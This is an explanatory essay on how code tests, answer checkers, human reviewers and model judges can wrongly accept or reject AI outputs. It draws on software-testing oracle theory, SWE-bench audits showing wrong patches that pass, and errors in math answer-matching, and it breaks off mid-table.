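# What code tests, answer checks, human reviewers and model judges can establish about AI outputs

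## What a verifier does and how its verdict can be wrong

A verifier is any procedure, program, person or model that accepts or rejects an output. People who use language models rely on verifiers because the models produce more code, mathematical answers, summaries and reports than anyone can read in full. They run generated code against tests, compare a final answer with an answer key, pay reviewers, or have a second language model (a model judge) grade the output. A developer may then report the share of accepted outputs as a benchmark score, show users only the outputs that passed, or train a model by rewarding it for each acceptance.

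The verifier's mistakes affect every one of these uses. Decades before language models existed, software testers faced the same problem of how to tell whether a program's output was right. Some of the vocabulary below comes from them.

### A sorting function

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. For any list, the person wants the function to return exactly the same numbers, smallest first, in a reasonable time and without disturbing anything else on the machine. These requirements are the intended criterion, but the person leaves most of them out of the request.

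The person writes a short program that calls the function on five lists and compares each result with an answer written beforehand. These answers are the reference. The applied criterion is what the program actually tests, which here is that the function returns the expected results for these five lists. The verdict is "accept" if all five results match and "reject" otherwise.

Suppose the model's function removes repeated numbers before it sorts, so that 3, 1, 3 comes back as 1, 3. If none of the five lists contains a repeat, the function passes. This is a false acceptance (a false positive), in which the verifier passes an output that fails the intended criterion. The opposite mistake is a false rejection (a false negative). For example, a correct function might return 1.0 where the typed answer has 1, and a checking program that compares the two as text will fail it.

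### The test oracle problem

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. In the sorting case, the oracle is the comparison with the typed answer. An oracle judges one behaviour at a time, so concluding from five correct behaviours that the function is correct requires a further inference.

The term seems to go back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In 1981 he described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which could take the form of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. (The tester Michael Bolton quotes the passage on his site, DevelopSense, mainly in order to disagree with it.)

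Howden's description assumes that such a mechanism exists. Elaine Weyuker argued in the early 1980s that it usually doesn't, at least not in a form practical enough to use. Her hardest cases were programs written to find answers that nobody yet has, which leaves nothing to compare the output with. According to *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, she thought testers get by on partial oracles. For example, a tester who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

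Howden's *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* describes two kinds of partial oracle, one that can only show that an output is wrong and one that can only show that it is right. The first, a necessity oracle, checks a condition that every correct output must meet. If a program merges two sorted files, for example, the length of the merged file must equal the sum of the input lengths. An output that fails this check is wrong, but one that passes may still have its records in the wrong order, so the only possible verdicts are "invalid" and "unknown". The second, a sufficiency oracle, checks a condition that guarantees a correct output. In the same example, the output is right if one input file is empty and the output is identical to the other file, and in every other case the check is inconclusive.

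A verifier with only two verdicts has to report "unknown" as one of them. An ordinary test suite reports it as "accept", so a pass does not always mean the output is correct. The check can still be useful. Howden tried a necessity oracle on a program that was supposed to total the financial transactions for each account. The program sometimes missed the change from one account to the next and carried a subtotal over into the wrong account. The oracle exposed the bug by comparing the number of totals in the output with the number of accounts that had financial records. It did not calculate the totals itself, so it would have accepted a program that printed the right number of wrong totals.

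Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl noted in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that earlier theoretical work on testing had largely overlooked oracles. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Oracles that come from a formal specification were the subject of 317, and 245 dealt with oracles that testers derive from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 covered faults like crashes, which count as wrong in nearly any program. Only 56 addressed what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

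Barr and colleagues describe the human as the final source of oracle information when automatic methods fall short, because a person may know a field's unwritten expectations and norms. They also report that human judgments can be badly wrong. For example, a tool called Daikon watches a program run and proposes rules that the program seems always to obey. Some of the rules are false, so a person has to pick out the true ones. In an experiment by Staats and others, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

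The survey also defines the two kinds of error formally, by comparing a real oracle with an ideal one that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is *sound* if the ideal one would accept everything it accepts, which rules out false acceptance. It is *complete* if it accepts everything the ideal one would accept, which rules out false rejection. Barr and colleagues say that oracles cannot in general have both properties. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier is sound if it rejects everything and complete if it accepts everything.

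### Three sources of error

A verdict can be wrong because the criterion is flawed, the reference is wrong, or the verifier misapplies a sound criterion. These errors need different fixes, but they are hard to tell apart from the verdict alone.

The function that dropped repeated numbers passed because no test included repeats, even though the checking program worked as written and every typed answer was correct. The essay on teaching relates Douglas Hoffman's argument that errors of this kind are inevitable in testing. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4 matches its expected result but is plainly broken. If the tester adds a time limit, the program might still corrupt memory, delete a file or send an unauthorised email, and no list of expected results covers everything a program could do to a machine. False rejections arise in the same way. Hoffman's example is a test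 that expects a printer to produce a page within a minute. If another computer has just sent a long document, the printer correctly prints that first and fails the test. DevelopSense gives two cases that depend more on people's needs than on machine states: a calculator that displays a correct 4 in white on a white background, and a calculation that differs from the reference in the tenth decimal place when only the first two or three matter.

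A wrong reference can produce a wrong verdict even when the criterion is exactly what the person wanted. If one of the five typed answers contains a slip, a correct sorting function fails, and only a function that makes the same slip can pass. Specifications can go out of date. A second program, written independently to supply the expected answers, may have bugs too, and a disagreement between the two programs doesn't show which is wrong. If both contain the same mistake, they can agree on a wrong answer. Howden worried about this when he built a second version of his accounts program to use as an oracle. The original detected the end of each account by a change in the account number, and that step was faulty. He gave the second version the number of records in each account in advance, so it didn't need that step.

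The remaining errors are errors of application, where the criterion and the reference are right but the verifier applies them incorrectly. For example, a checking program may have a bug, a tired reviewer may skip a line, or a model judge may overlook a requirement. These errors are not always clearly distinct from errors in the reference, because the same lapse can cause either. An expert who forgets a fact makes the reference wrong if she is writing the answer key, but makes an error of application if she is marking answers.

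Repeating a check helps when its errors are random. Barr and colleagues allow for oracles that return different verdicts on the same behaviour, and note that repeated sampling can give any desired level of confidence, provided that each verdict is right noticeably more than half the time. If a judge accepts a certain bad output 30% of the time, the majority verdict of eleven independent runs accepts it about 8% of the time. But if the judge accepts the output 70% of the time, because something about it is persuasive, the same majority vote raises that to about 92%.

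Neither repeating a check nor hiring a more careful reviewer will fix a bad criterion or a bad reference. A sorting function that fails only when numbers repeat will pass a test without repeated numbers every time, no matter how carefully someone applies the test.

### Error rates, and why precision moves

Here, an output is good if it meets the intended criterion and bad if it doesn't. A verifier's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects. If people accepted half of Daikon's incorrect rules, their specificity on those rules was 0.5.

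Someone holding an accepted output wants a different number, namely the chance that this output is good. That is precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. It follows from sensitivity and specificity only once one also knows what share of the outputs was good to begin with. Writing *p* for that share:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

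The top of the fraction is the good outputs that the verifier accepts. The bottom adds the bad ones that it accepts too.

The table compares two batches of 1,000 outputs, both checked by a verifier with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9. One batch has 600 good outputs, as a strong model might produce on easy tasks, and the other has 50.

| | 600 good, 400 bad | 50 good, 950 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 540 | 45 |
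| Bad outputs accepted | 40 | 95 |
| Total accepted | 580 | 140 |
| Precision | 93% | 32% |
| Total rejected | 420 | 860 |
| Good outputs among the rejected | 60 (14%) | 5 (0.6%) |

In both columns, 90% of the verifier's verdicts are right. Yet an accepted output is very probably good if it comes from the first batch and probably bad if it comes from the second. The second batch contains so many bad outputs that the tenth the verifier wrongly accepts outnumber all the good ones. With these error rates, most accepted outputs are bad whenever *p* is below 0.1, that is, when fewer than one output in ten is good.

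Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable in the second batch. One in seven outputs rejected in the first batch was good, while nearly all those rejected in the second were bad.

The pass rate can also be misleading. In the first batch, the verifier accepts 58% of the outputs and 60% are good, which is close enough for most purposes. In the second, it accepts 14% but only 5% are good, so the pass rate is almost three times the model's actual success rate. Correcting the pass rate requires estimates of the verifier's error rates.

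To raise precision in the second batch to 90% with the same sensitivity, the verifier could accept only 5 of the 950 bad outputs, which is a specificity of about 0.995. Hard tasks, where good outputs are rare, therefore need a much stricter verifier than easy ones, and strict checking tends to be most difficult on those tasks.

A verifier's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the outputs it checks, though people often quote them as fixed properties. An error rate measured on one model's outputs may therefore not hold for the next model's. If the five-list test rejects every function that crashes and accepts every function that drops repeats, its specificity is 0.9 when 90% of the bad functions crash and 10% drop repeats. It would fall to 0.5 for a later model whose bad functions split evenly between the two faults.

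### Where "ground truth" comes from

All these rates assume that somebody knows which outputs are good, which is usually called knowing the "ground truth". Barr and colleagues define ground truth in their survey as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and they say that no one can know it outside the most trivial cases. They need the concept to define terms such as "sound".

The "ground truth" column in a dataset contains the verdicts of a verifier. Someone looked at each output, ran a longer set of tests on it, or compared it with an accepted solution, and recorded the result. Each of these methods has a criterion, sometimes a reference, and its own errors. Bernot (1991) defines an oracle as a means of deciding whether a program behaves correctly "with respect to its specification". Similarly, a label is correct with respect to something that a person wrote down or had in mind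 when labelling, which may differ from what the person who set the task wanted.

Errors in the labels can make a flawless verifier measure worse than a flawed one. Suppose the labels for the batch with 50 good outputs again come from a procedure with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9. The procedure labels 140 outputs "good", of which 45 really are. A flawless verifier accepts only the 50 good outputs, and 45 of them are labelled "good", so its sensitivity measured against these labels is 45 out of 140, or 32%. A verifier that made all the same mistakes as the labelling procedure would have a measured sensitivity of 100%.

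One verifier may be a more trustworthy source of labels than another because it spent more time on each output, had information the other lacked, or is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the verifier under study. People can state and dispute these reasons, but calling the labels "ground truth" tends to hide that someone chose which verifier to trust.

Barr and colleagues do note that, from a purely philosophical point of view, one could define correctness as a human's subjective assessment, which would make the human oracle sound and complete by definition. This is somewhat persuasive when the judge set the task and the question is whether she likes the result. It is much less persuasive when a hired reviewer has to guess what she would like, since two reviewers may well guess differently. Even her own verdict could change, as it would if she approved the sorting function at a glance and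 then saw what happened to the second 3.

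## What passing a set of code tests shows

Most coding benchmarks grade models much as the five-list check graded the sorting function. Such checks cost little to run and usually give the same result each time.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned 2,294 real repairs to open-source Python projects into tasks for language models. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers propose code changes in "pull requests". The team collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 projects and looked for accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

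They then split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the tests for the task, and the remaining changes became the reference patch. They ran the edited test files once without the reference patch and once with it. A "fail-to-pass" test fails without the patch and passes with it, so it checks whether a proposed change resolves the issue. A "pass-to-pass" test passes both times and checks that existing features still work. They dropped any task without a fail-to-pass test.

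Grading a model's attempt goes as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests.
2. The model writes a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove.
3. The grading program restores the old code, installs it, adds the developer's test changes and applies the model's patch.
4. It runs the edited test files and reads the result of each test from the log.
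5. It records the issue as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that cannot be applied.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix gets no credit, so it scores the same as a patch that breaks something else or an attempt that produces no valid patch.

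The grading is meant to establish that a patch resolves the issue and breaks nothing, but it checks only whether a particular list of tests passes. For the median task, that list has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The grading program doesn't compare the model's patch with the reference patch line by line, so a patch that looks nothing like the reference can pass.

Most of the studies below use one of two subsets of the benchmark. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out tasks with vague issues or with tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, and kept 500.

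### What one failure or one pass supports

A failed test shows that the program did not do what the test requires on that input, provided the installation works and the test doesn't fail at random. If the test is right, a single failure shows that the program is incorrect, however many other tests pass. If the test checks for something the issue never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message, the failure shows only that the program doesn't conform to the test.

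Passing a set of tests shows that the code has the properties the tests checked, on the inputs they ran. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so a thousand tests leave almost all of them untried. Any conclusion about the rest assumes that the program treats an untried input much as it treats similar ones that passed. This is often true of ordinary code, which is why testing works as well as it does. It was false for the function that dropped repeated numbers, which failed on lists with repeats even though they look much like other lists.

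Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-ABS* that tests can miss a fault in two ways. Either no test runs the faulty code, or a test runs it without using an input that triggers the fault or without checking anything the fault affects. Their example of the second comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked to change how Django passes a database password to another program, so that it uses an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text before storing it. The original test ran the line that stores the password, but the only password it used was "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from various coding agents therefore passed without the conversion, although they would fail for a password stored as a number.

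### What a hundred random tests would show

Under certain conditions, a run of passes does support a number. Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from those the program will meet in real use, each draw independent of the others, and knows the right answer for each. Let θ be the program's failure rate, meaning the share of real-use inputs on which it is wrong. One test passes with probability 1 − θ, and *n* tests all pass with probability

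(1 − θ)^*n*

If test inputs are drawn independently at random, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − θ)^100 equal to 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), which is about 0.03. A program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound. The probability that this program fails on fewer than 3% of inputs is not necessarily 95%, because, as with precision, it also depends on how common good programs were to begin with.

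For larger *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 consecutive passes to bring it to 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. Even a bound of 3% may be too high to be useful, because a function that runs a million times a day and fails 3% of the time fails 30,000 times a day.

### Why hand-picked tests don't earn that bound

Hardly any real test suite meets these conditions, because programmers choose their test inputs. They try the example from the bug report, an empty list, and perhaps a negative number. The failure rate on inputs chosen this way has no known relation to the failure rate in use.

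The duplicate-dropping function always passes the test on the five hand-picked lists. If three in ten of the lists people sort contain a repeated number, it would pass a test on ten lists drawn at random from real use only about 3% of the time (0.7^10).

Choosing test inputs by hand is often a better way to find faults than sampling them at random, and it can be far better. If a program goes wrong only on 29 February, a hundred random dates will miss the fault about 93% of the time, but a tester who knows the calendar will try that date early on. When the hand-picked tests all pass, however, the tester can't estimate from them how many faults are left.

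The tests in SWE-bench are far from a random sample of real use. If the 52 tests of its median task were random draws from real use, passing them all would put an upper bound of about 5.6% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. But 51 of them check features that already worked, and only one checks the repair. Even if that test's input were drawn at random, passing it would give an upper bound of 95%, which is too high to be useful. The tests also share code and setup, so they aren't independent, and the developer who wrote them had one particular fix in mind and no reason to guard against mistakes that only a different fix would make.

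The bound also lapses if the tests helped to choose the program, as they do when an agent rewrites its code until everything passes.

### How often wrong patches pass

Researchers in automatic program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote the patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, whether or not it is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which researchers judged only 11 of 84 plausible patches for known bugs in Java programs to be correct. In other work from that year, most plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that misbehaved. Those repair tools had access to the tests, but agents on SWE-bench do not, so the same rates may not apply to them.

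For language models, an early demonstration was EvalPlus (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023). It added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short, self-contained functions, by altering existing test inputs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such alteration as removing or repeating a random item in a list. Repeating an item would expose the faulty sorting function. EvalPlus increased the number of tests 80-fold, by the count in *SWE-ABS*, and showed that the original tests were insufficient. The method doesn't transfer directly to SWE-bench, where a new test has to fit into a large codebase with many dependencies.

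SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks features tested in other files. Three tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced a total of 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, and Wang and colleagues ran the project's entire test suite on each. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. To rule out tests that fail at random, they ran each such test 20 more times with the reference patch. They also set aside patches that failed only tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines.

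Between 7.2% and 8.4% of each tool's passing patches were wrong, with an average of 7.8%, and the tools' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One issue concerned how Django encodes session data in an older format. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed a test of Django's existing decoding function, apparently because that function couldn't read the new output. Finding this error required no new tests or interpretation, which makes the 7.8% hard to dispute. It is also a low estimate, because the developers' tests also have gaps.

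UTBoost is a tool for filling such gaps. It gives the language model GPT-4o the issue, the codebase and the original tests, and has it find where new tests belong and then write them. The researchers run the new tests on the reference patch and the agents' patches, and two of them review any disagreement by hand. One weak task they found was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two no longer had the same length. It passed the original test but failed when only x had missing values.

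Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 599 patches that had passed on those 23 Lite tasks, 170 (28.4%) were wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages exclude every passing patch on the other 277 Lite tasks and 474 Verified tasks, and the researchers could identify insufficient tests only when some passing patch behaved differently from the reference. The share of wrong patches among passing patches across all of Lite must therefore be much lower than 28.4%.

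The same study found that SWE-bench also applied its tests incorrectly, because its grading program misread logs in which one test result ran over two lines. In one Django task, the program mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test, so the list of required tests contained the comment in place of a real test. Errors like this affected over half the tasks in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Fixing the log reader exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and the fixed log reader exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified.

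SWE-ABS, a later project with the same first author, targeted weak tests more aggressively. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the patch affects but no test had run. It then produced "mutants", which are versions of the reference patch with a subtle fault that the existing tests miss, and wrote more tests to catch them. By the end of 2025, the 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

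The first batch of generated tests lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for unrun lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutant-based tests increased it to 14.6. Most of the additional drop came from further checks on code that earlier tests had already run.

| Passing patches examined | Method | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 877 from three tools, all Verified tasks (Wang and colleagues) | All developer tests | 68 (7.8%) |
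| 599 on 23 weak Lite tasks (Yu and colleagues, UTBoost) | New tests, reviewed by hand | 170 (28.4%) |
| 584 on 26 weak Verified tasks (UTBoost) | New tests, reviewed by hand | 92 (15.7%) |
| 11,041 from 30 agents, all Verified tasks (Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS) | UTBoost's tests | 105 (1.0%) |
| The same 11,041 | SWE-ABS's tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The last two rows cover the same patches, but the share found wrong differs by a factor of 20. The low count may only mean that the second set of tests was weak too. The high count comes from SWE-ABS, and some of its tests were too strict at first. A manual inspection found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details peculiar to the reference patch. The researchers corrected those tests before arriving at 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar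 figure from a manual analysis of 251 patches written by one early agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed.

All these studies start from accepted patches, so they estimate precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct. For the top agent in SWE-ABS, it is about 79%. Specificity, the share of bad patches that the tests reject, looks worse. The original tests accepted 394 of that agent's 500 attempts and rejected 106, and SWE-ABS later rejected 83 of the 394. If the later verdicts are right, at least 83 of the accepted patches and at most 106 of the rejected ones were bad, so the original tests caught no more than 56% of the agent's bad patches. Precision stayed fairly high because most of the agent's patches were good.

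### When a patch differs from the reference

Most of these counts depend on treating the reference patch's behaviour as the right answer. A defender of the original scores could reply that an issue often has several good fixes, so a patch that behaves differently from the developer's may be just as correct.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a tool they built called PatchDiff, which gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes under one and fails under the other. They kept only tests that passed all 20 runs under one patch and failed at least once in 20 under the other. The tool found such a difference for 260 of the 877 passing patches, or 29.6%. The researchers then judged a sample of 77 of these by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results.

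They judged 22 of the 77 wrong, 4 correct and 51 impossible to decide.

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it reject ordinary points too when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. Six others among the 22 resolved the issue for only some valid inputs. Eleven of the 22 would have passed all the developers' tests.

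Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the reference made changes that the issue didn't require. The other two differed from it on a test that used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The 51 undecided cases make it hardest to give a single error rate. In one of them, matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user tried to save certain figures to a file. The reference patch and CodeStory's patch both stop the crash, but when the figure is reloaded, its drawing surface is available with the reference patch and empty with CodeStory's. The researchers couldn't determine from the issue or the project which behavior the user wanted.

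The objection is partly right. A difference from the reference is not in itself an error, and counting all 29.6% as wrong would claim far more than the evidence supports. The same applies to *SWE-Proof* (2026), which overturned 26.8% of test-passing patches for diverging from the reference. But in the study that reported the 29.6%, 22 of the 26 patches the researchers could judge were wrong. Extending their sample to all 877 patches, and adding those that only the developers' tests had caught, they estimate that at least 11% of passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of that range comes from issues that leave unclear what counts as a correct fix, and more testing can't narrow that part.

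### Tests that models write

UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PatchDiff all had a reference patch to compare with, and people checked at least part of their results. A developer with a new bug can still ask a model to write tests, but has no reference patch to help show whether those tests are right.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how good such tests are. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters to explore a codebase and write a script of ten tests for each issue. A second model wrote 26 candidate patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers discarded the candidates that did worst on the project's existing tests and ranked the rest by how many of the generated tests they passed. They then checked which patches were correct using SWE-bench's hidden tests, which have all the weaknesses described above.

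For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the leading correct patch and the leading incorrect one. Many tests passed on the unrepaired code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the correct patch, mostly because the test itself had a bug or crashed. Tests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by Agentless, an earlier system, had similar problems.

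A few tests, which the researchers call "toxic," passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. They were rare overall, but on some issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. One toxic test is enough to make an incorrect patch outscore a correct one if the two get the same results on every other test.

At least one of the 26 candidates was correct for 64.4% of the issues. Using tests to choose among them yielded a correct one for only 43.7%, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt. Adding a score from another model, trained to judge the agent's work by reading it, raised the 43.7% to 51%.

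Toxic tests can arise when a model misreads an issue. Its test then checks for the wrong behaviour, so patches based on the same misreading pass and correct patches fail. This is most likely when one model writes both the patch and the test. Howden had the same worry about his second accounts program.

The usual check on a generated test is whether it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference patch. This removes tests that crash or don't reproduce the bug, but it doesn't show how a test treats other patches. For example, a test that looks for the exact wording of the developer's error message passes this check, but it rejects every correct patch with different wording. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark designed to address this gap. Each task includes pools of correct and incorrect patches, which the generated tests have to tell apart.

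### What a pass leaves unexamined

A better test could check some of what a pass doesn't show. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives the example of a Django issue about escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses into links and depends on the output of escape(). The developer's tests check that output but never run urlize(), so a patch can make the requested change, break the links and still pass every test. Such interactions are easy to miss because the part that breaks may be far from the lines that changed.

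Patches can also contain changes nobody asked for. One patch that Wang and colleagues examined fixed a Django bug correctly but also repeated a nearby line for no apparent reason, which put duplicate entries in a list. The benchmark's tests didn't cover that list closely enough to detect the duplicates.

Security is harder to test, even with random inputs. The 3% bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Random tests would almost never find a fault that affects one input in a billion, yet an attacker who knows that input can trigger the fault every time. Yu and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may lack input checks or error handling, which often stop such attacks.

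Tests of behaviour don't measure maintainability. If one patch changes two lines and another copies two hundred lines into a new file and edits the copy, both get the same result as long as they behave the same way. The difference matters a great deal to the project's developers, because with the second patch they would have to fix every later bug in both copies. Automatic style checks catch stray spaces and similar problems, but a person usually has to read a patch to judge whether it is clear, fits the rest of the project and is worth keeping.

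## Checking a final answer against a reference answer

Many problems in mathematics and science end in a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a set, which a program can compare with a reference answer. The program checks only one line, but it has to accept every way a person or model might write the correct value and reject everything else.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a checker rejecting a correct answer. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5, independently of the others. There are 35 ways to choose the four islands, so the answer is 35 × (1/5)^4 × (4/5)^3, or 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal to 448/15625, but the reference answer was the fraction, so an exact-match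 checker rejected the decimal.

### From output to verdict

A rule-based checker is a program that follows hand-written rules. It usually takes four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the model's text.
2. It normalises the answer and the key, which means putting both into a standard form.
3. It compares them as strings, as numbers or as symbolic expressions.
4. It returns a verdict.

Each step can go wrong. To find out how often, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false rejection. Xin then ran the rewrites and some deliberately wrong answers through four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. The default configuration looks for answers in LaTeX (the typesetting language for mathematics), and the other looks for plain expressions such as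 1/2. The third checker cleans up the answer and the reference and compares them as strings. The fourth, a cascade, tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

Prompts usually include an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box, and the rule-based checker of Cai and colleagues reads the last box in the output. If a model solves the problem but omits the box, the checker has nothing to compare. Other checkers are designed to receive the answer alone. When Xin put correct answers in a box, the string comparison accepted none of them, the plain configuration of Math-Verify accepted 8% and the default accepted 75%. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, since each program works as designed, but using such a checker with the wrong extraction step still causes correct answers to be rejected.

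To normalise answers, a checker may delete spaces or replace `\dfrac` with `\frac`, which prints the same fraction at a different size. Somebody has to anticipate each variation. For example, both configurations of Math-Verify rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop followed it. Rules that remove too much can make the checker accept wrong answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 18.8, for the key 18.8°, as a correct answer that a checker may reject. Ignoring units would fix that case, but the checker would then also accept 18.8 centimetres for 18.8 metres. Some rules have no safe setting. For example, much of the world writes 3.14 as 3,14, which can also be a list containing 3 and 14.

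A string comparison fails on the islands problem however well the checker normalises spaces and commands. A numerical comparison gets it right. It converts both answers to decimals and allows a small difference, because a number like 600/7 has no finite decimal form. Xin's cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10^−4, so it accepts an answer *a* for a key *k* if

|*a* − *k*| ≤ 10^−4 × |*k*|

For the islands problem, this tolerance allows an error of about 0.000003. For a key of 10,000 it allows an error of 1, so 10,001 passes. That may be acceptable for a distance in metres, but it is wrong for the number of ways to seat some guests. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose key was 10,000 or more. The resulting false acceptance rate of 16% depends entirely on how many large keys the test included. A fixed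 tolerance can also accept wrong answers when the key is small. For example, a margin of 0.01 would accept 0.02 for the islands problem.

To compare formulas, a checker can parse both into expressions and use an algebra program to test whether their difference simplifies to zero. This works only if the checker can parse the notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about the diagonals of an *n*-sided polygon. The reference answer was the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's equivalent answer, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. In another example, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a checker that doesn't use the question can't determine that π/4 is an angle.

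Sometimes the comparison produces no verdict because the program crashes, runs out of time or can't parse the answer. Xin's cascade gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, including every rewritten set and every fraction not in lowest terms, and was right about the rest. A benchmark has to accept or reject each answer, so a failure to parse can easily be recorded as a rejection. Counting failures as rejections also distorts measurements of the checker. A program that crashes on every wrong answer of some kind would appear to have perfect specificity on those answers.

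### How much the configuration matters

The full audit covers 307,420 verdicts across 43 kinds of rewriting and alteration. The table gives each checker's results on the meaning-preserving rewrites it is meant to handle.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default (LaTeX) | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
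| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Every rejection in the table is an error, so a model could get quite different scores for the same correct answers depending on the checker. Benchmark reports rarely state the configuration, according to Xin. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. By the audit's category counts, nearly half of these disagreements came from LaTeX forms that the plain configuration doesn't claim to read. A user can avoid some of the problem by turning on both kinds of extraction for the model's answer, as Cai and colleagues did in one experiment.

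Xin applied the rewrites mechanically, and real models don't add stray line breaks or full stops at the same rate, so these percentages are not error rates for any real model. The mix of tests also affects the audit's claim that spaces and punctuation cause 93% of the default configuration's failures. About half the test pairs were in that category. The default rejected 37% of them, but it also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, which contributed little to the total only because there were so few. A full stop should never change a verdict, and fixing that is easy. But the fix may not remove most false rejections in practice, because the studies of real outputs point to other causes.

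### Error rates on real answers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers written by models. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 answers, including some from a fifth dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The table shows the checkers' sensitivity (the study calls it recall) on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

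| Checker | Four mathematics datasets | Average | Physics, finance and other subjects |
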